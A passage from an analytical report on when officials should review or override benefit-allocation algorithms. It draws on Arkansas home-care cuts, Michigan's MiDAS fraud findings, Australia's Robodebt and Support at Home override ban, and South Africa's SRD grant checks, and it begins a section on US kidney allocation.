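Huq replies that correcting cases one at a time can leave a bad algorithm in use for longer, and would rather have experts examine its code and monitor its results. Citron also wants systematic checks, with published code and a set of test cases written by independent policy experts. Agencies would run the tests before launch, during implementation and after every policy change. Systematic checks make rare faults easier to detect. If a fault affects one applicant in 100 and a caseworker handles 20 applications a month, that caseworker will see it about once every five months and may think it is a one-off. An auditor with 10,000 files would have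 about 100 examples.

But an auditor who works only from stored records cannot count departing carers if the form never asked about them. The nurse can, and can report the problem without having the power to override anything. The report helps only if someone pays attention to it. Elish notes that at Three Mile Island, filters had been clogging for some time and the managers had ignored the problem. This argument therefore supports keeping staff in contact with applicants and giving them a way to report faults, which an agency could do without having anyone review each decision.

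### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the algorithm must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves much of the detail to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

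Under this approach, Taylor would have to show that the system was bad, and its mistake about her would not be enough to prove that. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where society accepts that some convictions will be wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair to Taylor, because a defendant gets a hearing before the verdict. She would also struggle to use the right on her own, since the evidence about calibration is in thousands of other people's files. A regulator or a group of claimants could use the right more effectively.

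Huq also argues that machines should make only decisions that have enough past data and something measurable to predict, and that don't call for ethical judgment. Predicting which applicants will end up in hospital might meet those conditions. But whether those applicants should get care before people who are lonely or in pain is an ethical question, and someone has to settle it before an algorithm can rank the applicants.

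### Which arguments depend on accurate reviewers?

Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide work. Policymakers fall into it when they assume that adding a person adds only that person's strengths. The combination may be as slow as the human and as rigid as the software. A test of human review therefore has to compare the algorithm alone with the algorithm and reviewer together, on similar cases.

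| What the official is for | Does it depend on the reviewer being accurate? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from a rule that doesn't fit | Yes | Review adds more mistakes than it removes, judged by the programme's purpose |
| Hearing facts the agency lacks | Yes | An appeal brings out the same facts before any harm occurs |
| Showing respect by listening | No | Applicants feel no more respected, or the official cannot act on what they say |
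| Answering for the result | No, but the official needs real power | The official takes the blame for choices that other people made |
| Raising the alarm | Partly, since staff must notice faults but need not decide each case well | Audits find the same faults sooner |

The two arguments that depend entirely on accuracy get weaker as algorithms improve, and may already be weak for routine claims. Respect and accountability would still matter even if the algorithm made very few mistakes, and Crootof and colleagues accept that a regulator may want a person involved even if performance suffers somewhat. In the example of 1,000 applications, involving a person led to eight more wrong decisions. Someone who values a hearing for its own sake can think it worth those errors, but the people harmed may be applicants whose cases the algorithm alone would have decided correctly.

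## What happened when benefits and emergency grants were decided without staff?

Between 2013 and 2022, Michigan, Arkansas, Australia and South Africa each let software make benefit decisions that no official checked or could change. Courts later ruled against three of the four programmes, and in Michigan the agency reversed most of its findings. These cases are well documented because they went wrong and people sued, so they can't show how often removing officials causes harm, but they are more useful for working out what caused it.

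Michigan used its system to accuse people of fraud, and Australia used its system to demand money back. These two of the four programmes did not allocate anything, and a mistake brought a penalty or a debt. Their error rates are a poor guide to errors in home care or emergency cash, partly because a finding of fraud requires evidence of intent and an award of care does not. Their method is still relevant to allocation. Both systems inferred facts about people from records that were incomplete or too coarse, and decisions often took effect before anyone had checked the inferences. South Africa's emergency grant works in much the same way.

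### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, a nurse from Arkansas' Department of Human Services visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care they would get. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the state, reports that nurses asked about 30 questions until 2013 and more than 280 after that. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one called ARChoices, which pays for help with tasks such as bathing so that people can stay out of nursing homes. Nurses still asked the questions, but algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups decided the hours.

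The nurse scored how much help a person needed with eating, using the toilet or moving in bed, generally on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), and recorded diagnoses and treatments. The software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same weekly hours. Like Ruth Harmer's nurse, these nurses could affect the result only through the answers they entered. They also did not know how the software turned answers into groups.

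A state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The department released no figures on the size of the cuts, but the seven people who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Most of the hundred or so people who went to Legal Aid had lost between 20 and 60 per cent. People with the largest cuts had the most reason to call a lawyer, so both figures probably overstate the typical cut.

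The lawsuits uncovered faults that no applicant could have found alone. The Markup (2020) reports that the company running the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. At a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. The department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind each group's hours. The director of the division in charge testified that they did not understand the algorithm and did not know of anyone in the department who could explain it. The state therefore could not justify a person's group or the hours that came with it.

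The courts ruled on the narrower ground of notice. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, because the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not given adequate notice of how it was changing the way it set hours. The court dismissed her other claims, which concerned whether the state had ascertainable standards (ones that applicants can find out). In the state case, a judge ruled in May 2018 that the department had not told the public how significant the change was when it proposed the rule. According to the department, the judge barred it from using the formula until it had adopted the rule properly.

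Neither judgment gave the decision back to nurses. The federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours. The state then brought back the same method as an emergency rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that the state had adopted that rule properly, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A ruling about notice can delay a bad formula without requiring the agency to improve it.

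The disputes continued under a later tool. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) reports that the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people, who said it had cut or ended their care while their appeals were pending.

The cuts may also have saved less than they seemed to. The state estimated that a person on ARChoices cost Medicaid $18,170 on average, while a person in an institution cost $50,100. The programme's services made up about $8,500 of the ARChoices figure, so cutting them by 43 per cent would save about $3,700 per person. If one such cut pushed someone into a nursing home, the extra cost would cancel the savings from nearly nine people.

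### Fraud findings in Michigan

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide whether someone claiming benefits had committed fraud. From October 2013, a computer system called MiDAS identified suspected fraud and imposed penalties. It passed some cases to an investigator and decided the rest by itself.

The way the agency used wage records caused some of the errors. Employers reported wages for each quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earned each week. A worker might earn $3,900 in the first three weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits. Averaging those wages over the quarter gives $300 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $300 of earnings in every week on benefits.

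MiDAS also failed to read some of the evidence people sent in. Government Technology reports that by mid-2014, judges hearing appeals were seeing records that the agency had already received and that disproved the accusations. In July 2014, one judge dismissed a fraud finding and blamed the system's inability to read such information. Consultants hired by the state mostly praised the system's efficiency. In 2015, two law professors asked the US Department of Labor to investigate. One of them told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send a person five or six notices about one claim and then a fraud notice for each.

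The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, 13 months after the judge's remark. Until then, a successful appeal cleared only the person who brought it, and the system kept running. Only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings from that period (4,955) went through an appeal.

The often-quoted figure that MiDAS was wrong 93 per cent of the time comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's larger final review gives a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

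| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The difference suggests that investigators prevented some false accusations, but cases were not assigned to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, if MiDAS tended to decide cases without staff when the claimant had not replied, that group would have contained more unproven accusations regardless of who decided them. The reviewing officials also had information that the original decision-makers lacked. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's interim report on the cases that involved staff, attributes 15 per cent of reversals to new information that the agency obtained by contacting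 the claimant.

The same interim report helps explain why so many findings failed even when staff had taken part. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Investigators who accepted these averages repeated the computer's error.

In most of the cases reversed in the final review, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to cheat. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of fraud accusations that failed, not the share of people who were entitled to the money. Like any reversal rate, it also depends on which cases were re-examined.

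The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a separate $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused. Bridge Michigan reports that the state also awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, though it would have had to replace the ageing system eventually.

### Debts in Australia

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, checks what people say they earned against what their employers tell the tax office. When the two differed, an officer used to look into the case and could ask the person or the employer for payslips. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, Centrelink largely dropped that step. *Automated decision-making* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) explains that it instead raised debts from averaged income.

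This was Michigan's mistake over a longer period. If someone earns A$26,000 in the first six months of a year and then claims benefits, their average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights they were on benefits. Averaging is accurate for people with steady incomes, but many people claim unemployment benefits because their income has just stopped. People who received a letter had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

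The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. According to the Australian Government, the commission found serious failings in the public service and in the institutional checks that should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

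The averaged debts would have been just as wrong if officers had calculated them by hand. But an officer who had to obtain payslips first would have seen which weeks the person had worked. Centrelink could raise debts so quickly because it had dropped this step, which had kept them accurate, and the same decision led to both the bad rule and the missing review.

The commission made 56 recommendations. Two were about automated decisions, and neither required an official to check every decision. The first was for a consistent legal framework, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would describe their automated systems in plain language, and outside experts could inspect how those systems reach their results. The second was to give a public body the job of monitoring and auditing such systems.

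The government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. An April opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that there was still no legal framework and no monitoring body, and Australia's Ombudsman has found recommendations unmet in aged care. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is more positive about the reforms. He argues that they protect individual rights better and may help against faults that affect many people, though this is untested. He also argues that they do little about the deeper causes.

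The government had to refund or cancel at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts that Robodebt had raised against about 433,000 people. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Emergency grants in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with no income. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370 (about $23). Because the grant was new, software did not replace officials. People can apply for other grants at offices of the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), where staff help them, but from April 2022 they could apply for this one only online.

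Software checks each applicant's means in two ways. It looks for the person in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and it checks with the person's bank how much money came in that month. An applicant who received more than R624 gets no grant. If the two checks disagree, the bank check overrides the database check. SASSA repeats the bank check every month.

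This programme is far larger than the other three. In March 2023 about 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told the appeal court that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing automated decisions with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis". A rough calculation supports him. At five minutes per person per month, the work would take 1.25 million hours a month, or about 7,800 full-time officials. Checking only refusals, at the March 2023 rate, would still take about 3,000 officials.

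Both checks wrongly exclude people. Both sides accepted in court that the databases are out of date. As a result of these outdated records, a person who has lost a job or left college may still appear as employed or funded. The bank check counts any deposit as income, even a loan, a gift or a relative's money in a shared account.

Nobody has established how many people this affects. The organisations that sued, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, relied on a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate was based on the age of the employment data and how often people change jobs, not on a review of refused applications, and the court did not adopt it. If it was right, wrong refusals were saving the state about R19 billion a year at the original R350 rate, and an agency under pressure to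 cut spending would have little reason to look for such errors.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million after new regulations took effect in April 2022. Some of the fall came from the regulations lowering the income limit from R595 to R350, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the updated digital process. Approvals recovered to 8.3 million after a legal settlement raised the income limit to R624.

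Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. The tribunal had human members, but the regulations barred applicants from giving it evidence that they had not submitted with the original application, and the online form had no place for extra documents. Someone whom a database wrongly listed as employed could not prove otherwise. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the two organisations say that 99 per cent of appeals failed. That rate is little evidence that the refusals were correct, because the tribunal could not look at the evidence that would show a mistake.

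In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa declared both automated checks unconstitutional, along with the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence. Judge Leonard Twala ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He accepted that such a large programme needs protection against fraud, but found that the government had kept using checks it knew were inaccurate in order to limit the number of recipients and the cost.

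Twala ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, but he did not order it to have officials decide them. He criticised the regulations for leaving officials with "unfettered discretion" over conflicts between the two checks. The judgment also dealt with the 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants who did not receive their money each month, a problem that reviewing eligibility decisions would not have fixed.

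The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers admitted that outdated databases could exclude people wrongly, but said that applicants could appeal and have their information corrected. One judge asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who were too poor to buy a phone. The National Treasury warned that the changes would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. This estimate covers a larger grant and a higher income limit, not correcting errors or hiring reviewers. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

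### Bad rules and missing reviewers

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine a careful official in each programme who has to follow the same rule as the software. The rule caused the harm if the official would have made the same mistake, and the lack of review caused it if the official would have noticed the mistake and been able to correct it.

| Fault | Could an official bound by the same rule have corrected it? | What would fix it for everyone |
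|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: software mishandled two conditions | No, though a nurse might have noticed that the hours were too low | Correcting the software |
| Michigan and Australia: averaged wages | No, and in Michigan staff repeated the mistake | Using weekly or fortnightly earnings |
| Michigan: software did not read claimants' evidence | Yes, by reading the file | Software that can read the evidence, or staff who do |
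| South Africa: databases out of date | No, unless the official could accept newer evidence | Updating the databases |
| South Africa: any deposit counted as income | No, unless the official could ask what the deposit was for | A narrower definition of income, with a way to apply it |

Most of these faults were in the rules, the software or the data. Pre-launch tests of the kind Citron proposes could have found several of them by comparing the software's results on old cases with payslips or nurses' assessments.

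But the repairs in the right-hand column took years, when they happened at all. In the meantime, an official with the power to accept a payslip or restore someone's hours could have helped. In South Africa, even with a perfect definition of income, someone, or more capable software, would have to find out whether a deposit was wages or a loan. The clearest case of harm caused only by the lack of review was in Michigan, where some people had already sent in the evidence that cleared them and an official only had to read it.

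## What happened when Australia barred aged-care assessors from overriding the algorithm?

A trained assessor interviews each older person who applies to Support at Home, Australia's national home-care programme, and a second official signs the result. Since the programme began on 1 November 2025, neither has been allowed to change the level of ongoing support that an algorithm assigns. The dispute in Australia is about whether officials should be able to override the algorithm. Nurses in Arkansas were in a similar position, but the lawsuits there were mostly about whether the state had given proper notice.

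### How an interview becomes a funding level

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officials told a Senate inquiry that this can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). The questionnaire contains 11 clinically validated tests, including a mobility index, a depression scale and a memory test, and the assessor uses many of them only if the person meets set criteria. About 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone.

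An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, which sets the amount of support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and briefings released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the calculation. The algorithm starts with what the person can and cannot do, then accounts for how well their needs are already being met. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. This last layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from past data.

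The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, which is fair because its fixed equations give the same level for the same answers. But the Aged Care Rules 2025, the legal instrument that defines the levels, set out only the algorithm's first two layers, so applicants could not reproduce the full calculation from the Rules and their own answers.

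A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon help arrives.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the inquiry that these notes help the assessor write a support plan but do not enter the algorithm. If Ruth Harmer applied to Support at Home, the help she gets from her daughter might count as a need already met, which could lower her level. Unless a scored question covered the daughter's move abroad, the assessor could record it only in a note. The note might affect how Harmer's support plan allocated her funding, but not how much funding she received.

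The second official, called an assessment delegate, is legally the decision-maker. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if the delegate couldn't change the result. Atkinson called the role "a point of check and balance" and said that the delegate makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Without the power to override the result, the delegate can catch a wrongly entered answer but can't correct a wrong level that follows from correct answers.

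### How the override disappeared

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022, assessors tried it on actors playing older people in a small trial overseen by Flinders University. The assessors could override its results. A three-month national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments.

The released papers include a review of that trial by the consultancy Taylor Fry. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The review also found that under 3 per cent of participants, or fewer than 661 people, completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably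 because few met the criteria. Assessors rarely used the memory tests until the department reminded them about the tests partway through the trial.

Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how much final responsibility a person kept. But Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The department has since pointed to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. The original decision came before that financial year began, so the assessments cannot have informed it, though the government could have used them to reconsider it.

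Assessors had expected to keep the power to override the algorithm, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site critical of the change. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told the site that the system betrayed the group's intentions.

Just before the launch, officials had talking points ready for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. They were to describe the change as a clarification of when assessors "may override" the result. The accompanying list of likely questions included one about "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments and that the department would monitor it.

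Assessors may still override the tool to recommend a different kind of care, such as end-of-life care, a short restorative programme or a residential home, but they may not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The rule makes no exception for First Nations people, and the department instead recommended using the tool's culturally appropriate tests for them. The software still offers the override and prompts assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with assessors' employers.

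The department had a legal reason as well as a practical one. The Rules prescribe the criteria for each level, and a delegate cannot approve a level that doesn't follow from them. A delegate can ask for an error in the assessment to be corrected within 42 days, and an applicant has 28 days to request a review. Otherwise, the delegate has to approve the level even if they believe it is unsafe.

### Why the department wanted one rule

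The old system gave assessors wide discretion, and Pugh told the inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received very different awards depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of approvals under the previous programme, Home Care Packages, were at level four, the highest, but the figure was as high as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had been given more than they needed, citing the A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up.

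A gap of that size is a serious problem. Someone approved for care in a 60 per cent jurisdiction was at least 2.4 times as likely to get the top level as approved people overall. Differences in health, or in who gets as far as an assessment, could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it. Because approval rates compare different groups of people, the department would need to have two assessors independently assess the same people to measure how much depends on the assessor.

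The A$4 billion in unspent funds is weaker evidence. People may not have needed some of it, but they also leave funds unspent for reasons that have little to do with the assessor's judgment, such as being unable to find a provider or saving for when they are frailer.

Barring overrides also removes only one source of inconsistency. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, acknowledged at its February meeting that the earlier arrangements were inequitable. But its members said that assessors' uneven training was still producing different assessments, and that assessors had limited access to clinical information. Two people with the same needs can therefore get different levels if their assessors choose different answers.

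The department accepts that the answers matter. Pugh said the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that when the news covered people with inappropriate results, the department blamed what assessors had entered. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that this "missed the point". Wrong answers probably do cause some wrong levels, and better training would reduce those, but it would not help someone whose answers are all correct and whose level is still too low.

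The ban may even make the answers less reliable. An assessor who thinks a level is too low but cannot override it has a reason to choose a more severe answer next time. An override comes with a written reason that an auditor can count and question, but an exaggerated answer looks like any other. If assessors respond this way, they will still be using discretion, but the department will not be able to see it.

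### Who might the algorithm fail?

Motor neurone disease is hard to account for in any assessment of present need because it destroys the nerves that control movement, and a person who can walk and wash today may be unable to do either within months. The first two layers of the algorithm concern what people can do and how well their needs are met now. The charity MND Australia said in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the system was failing people with the disease, and asked investigators to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it.

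An override would help people with motor neurone disease, but it may not be the best remedy. The disease is known to progress quickly, so the Rules could give everyone with the diagnosis a higher level from the start, including people whose assessor would not have used an override. Until the Rules change, the case for an override is stronger because reassessment is slow. In October 2025, people outside hospital waited an average of 53.5 days for an assessment.

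One complaint from assessors was that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which also reported that hundreds of older people said their support had been downgraded. The inquiry heard about roughly 800 requests for internal review. People who feel wronged are more likely to come forward than people who are content, so these accounts and requests show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

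A commentary in Aged Care Insite warns that each of the 11 tests has some error and that the errors compound. If, hypothetically, each test were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57 per cent of the time. That is close to the worst case, because most people do not take every test and one wrong score may not move a person to another level. The commentary's stronger objection is that no studies have examined how well integrated assessments of this kind predict the services people later use or what happens to them, so nobody can say how good the algorithm is. It also suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would.

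The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the whole system, accepts in her Senate submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that the government designed the algorithm to make assessments consistent. But she argues that the tool, along with co-payments and other features of the programme, also rations care and limits spending. In her view, delays and inadequate support are hastening people's decline and sending some into hospitals or residential homes, which puts more pressure on the government's budget.

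Her submission covers many faults, and the executive summary does not separate the harm done by the algorithm from the harm done by long waits or high charges, which an override would not fix. She also criticises the programme for relying on people to complain after something has gone wrong. An assessor allowed to override the algorithm could correct the level before it took effect, without waiting for a complaint.

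### What did the Ombudsman find?

By April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, was investigating complaints about the tool but not, at that stage, the algorithm itself, a distinction that critics found absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Aged Care Guide reports that 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return.

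The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main reasons. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results. The department had also not complied with two of the recommendations made after Robodebt.

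The Ombudsman said that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in one of the released emails that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the equations were simple enough to inspect, while the Ombudsman meant that the public had not been able to inspect them.

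The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce the algorithm's results. The department could test this by giving a few researchers 100 anonymised sets of answers and checking whether they arrive at the same levels as the algorithm.

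The testing was also disputed. The Aged Care Guide reports evidence at a Senate estimates hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, but the department, in its response to the Ombudsman, cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones. Both accounts could be true if the trial tested the questions and supplied data, and the finished algorithm did not decide anyone's funding until the launch. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department had run its trials and consultations on older versions of the tool, before the current law.

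The findings of the Ombudsman's office are about law, explanation and administration. They establish that a delegate who sees a bad result cannot fix it, which is a serious fault in accountability however rare bad results are. The office did not check the algorithm's results for clinical accuracy or estimate how often they were wrong, so its findings do not show whether an override would correct more mistakes than it introduced.

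### Who should be able to change the result?

Four bodies have proposed returning some power to people, but they differ on who should have it.

| Proposal | Who could change a result | When | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition bill | Qualified assessors | When the tool seems not to reflect the person's real needs | Passed the Senate, then stalled |
| Ombudsman | Assessment delegates | When a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
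| Senate committee | Clinicians | When they disagree with the algorithm | Recommended in November |
| Government | A senior decision-maker in the department | In complex or exceptional cases | Expected to start in January 2027 |

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, brought the bill to parliament in June, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). It passed the Senate, where the government has no majority. But it also needed the support of the lower house, and Aged Care Insite reports that the governing Labor party moved to shut down debate on it.

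While the bill was still in the Senate, the government offered instead to give the final say to the System Governor, the head of the department. Ageing Australia welcomed this as "people making decisions about people". It represents care providers, who are paid out of the awards and so have an interest in larger ones. HelloCare dismissed the plan as a modest administrative fix because ordinary assessors would still have to accept the algorithm's result.

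The clear advantage of the government's plan is that a single office can treat similar cases alike more easily than thousands of assessors can. But the office will see only the cases that someone escalates, and those applicants will have to wait for a further decision. A long wait could be as bad as a refusal for someone with motor neurone disease.

The test for changing a result may matter more than who applies it. Under a "clinically inappropriate" test, a clinician has to explain why the level is unsafe or unsuitable. A "not in the person's best interests" test sets hardly any limit on decisions about money, since almost every applicant would be better off with more help. If assessors took those words literally, they could raise nearly every award, and the differences between generous and strict assessors would return. A law could avoid this by requiring assessors to identify a specific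 unmet need and give a written reason.

The Senate Community Affairs References Committee began its *Support at Home Program* (2025) inquiry three days after the programme started, and published an interim report in late November 2026. The report recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms and that the government review what people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care and wanted the law changed immediately.

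About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before the ban took effect. Overrides could not have shortened that wait, because these people had no result to override. Many others wait after their assessment for a place to become available. A low priority category can lengthen this second wait, but the 83,000 additional places the government released in 2025–26 and the 32,000 it released this financial year will probably shorten it more than any override could.

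The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The results could be useful outside aged care. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that algorithms are also assessing needs in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians.

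### What data would settle the question?

Comparing results before and after 1 November 2025 would not isolate the effect of the ban, because a new Aged Care Act and a new programme, with its own funding levels and charges, began on the same day. If more older people went into hospital afterwards, nobody could tell from that comparison which change was responsible.

The department could learn more by taking a random sample of, say, 2,000 completed assessments and having two clinicians independently read each whole file, including the free-text notes, and choose a level without seeing the algorithm's. The original assessors could also record the level they would have chosen and why, with no effect on the award. Even this record would be new, since officials at the Senate hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

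The sample would then show whether allowing overrides reduces mistakes. If the clinicians found 200 of the 2,000 levels wrong and the assessors would have corrected 120 of those, overrides would reduce mistakes only if the assessors wrongly changed fewer than 120 of the 1,800 correct levels. The clinicians will also sometimes disagree with each other, and if they chose different levels for a quarter of the files, the sample could identify only the clearest mistakes.

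The same 50 files could test the department's main worry if assessors from different jurisdictions each judged all of them. If assessors from the places with the highest level-four rates awarded much more than the others, an unrestricted override would probably bring back the old inequality. If the assessors mostly agreed, the department's case for the ban would be much weaker.

The department could start by running the current algorithm on the answers from the 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, when officials still had discretion over awards, and comparing the results with what those officials approved. The comparison would show whether the algorithm awards less overall, as the Aged Care Insite commentary suggests, and which groups it treats most differently, though not whether the algorithm or the officials were right. The clinicians could read those groups' files first.

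None of this would show whether people live better. To find out, the government could restore the override in a few randomly chosen regions and compare them with the rest on hospital admissions, moves into residential homes and unspent funds. If parliament restores it everywhere at once, there will be no regions left to compare. The trial would also have to measure how the higher awards affect people still waiting. If overrides raised 1,000 awards by A$10,000 a year each, they would use A$10 million a year, enough to pay for 400 new places at an illustrative A$25,000 each. The extra help might be worth more than those places if it kept enough people out of hospital, but only a trial that followed both groups could show that.

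## What happens when people may depart from the ranking, as with donated organs?

In American organ transplantation, software ranks the patients who could use each donated organ, but unlike in Australian home care, people can depart from its order. They can do so at the organ procurement organisation, a regional body that recovers organs from donors and offers them to hospitals, and on the hospital's transplant team, which accepts or refuses an organ for each of its patients. When a kidney goes to someone lower on the list, a higher-ranked patient misses out on it. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), about 100,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant at any time, most of them for a kidney, and hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025.

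### How the match run works

The procurement organisation enters details of the donor's organs into a national matching system. For each kidney, the software ranks the eligible patients in a list called the match run. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, explain that a patient's place depends mainly on waiting time. Children, people near the donor and people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys also get priority.

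The order also depends on the kidney. The Kidney Donor Profile Index estimates how long a kidney will last from facts such as the donor's age and history of diabetes, and scores it from 0 per cent (longest) to 100 per cent (shortest). *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) describes four bands, 0–20, 21–34, 35–85 and 86–100 per cent, each with its own priorities. Patients also get a score based on their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. *Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains that patients with the longest expected survival have priority for kidneys in the best band. Half of the kidneys in that band are still working after about 11 years, compared with fewer than six years for the worst band.

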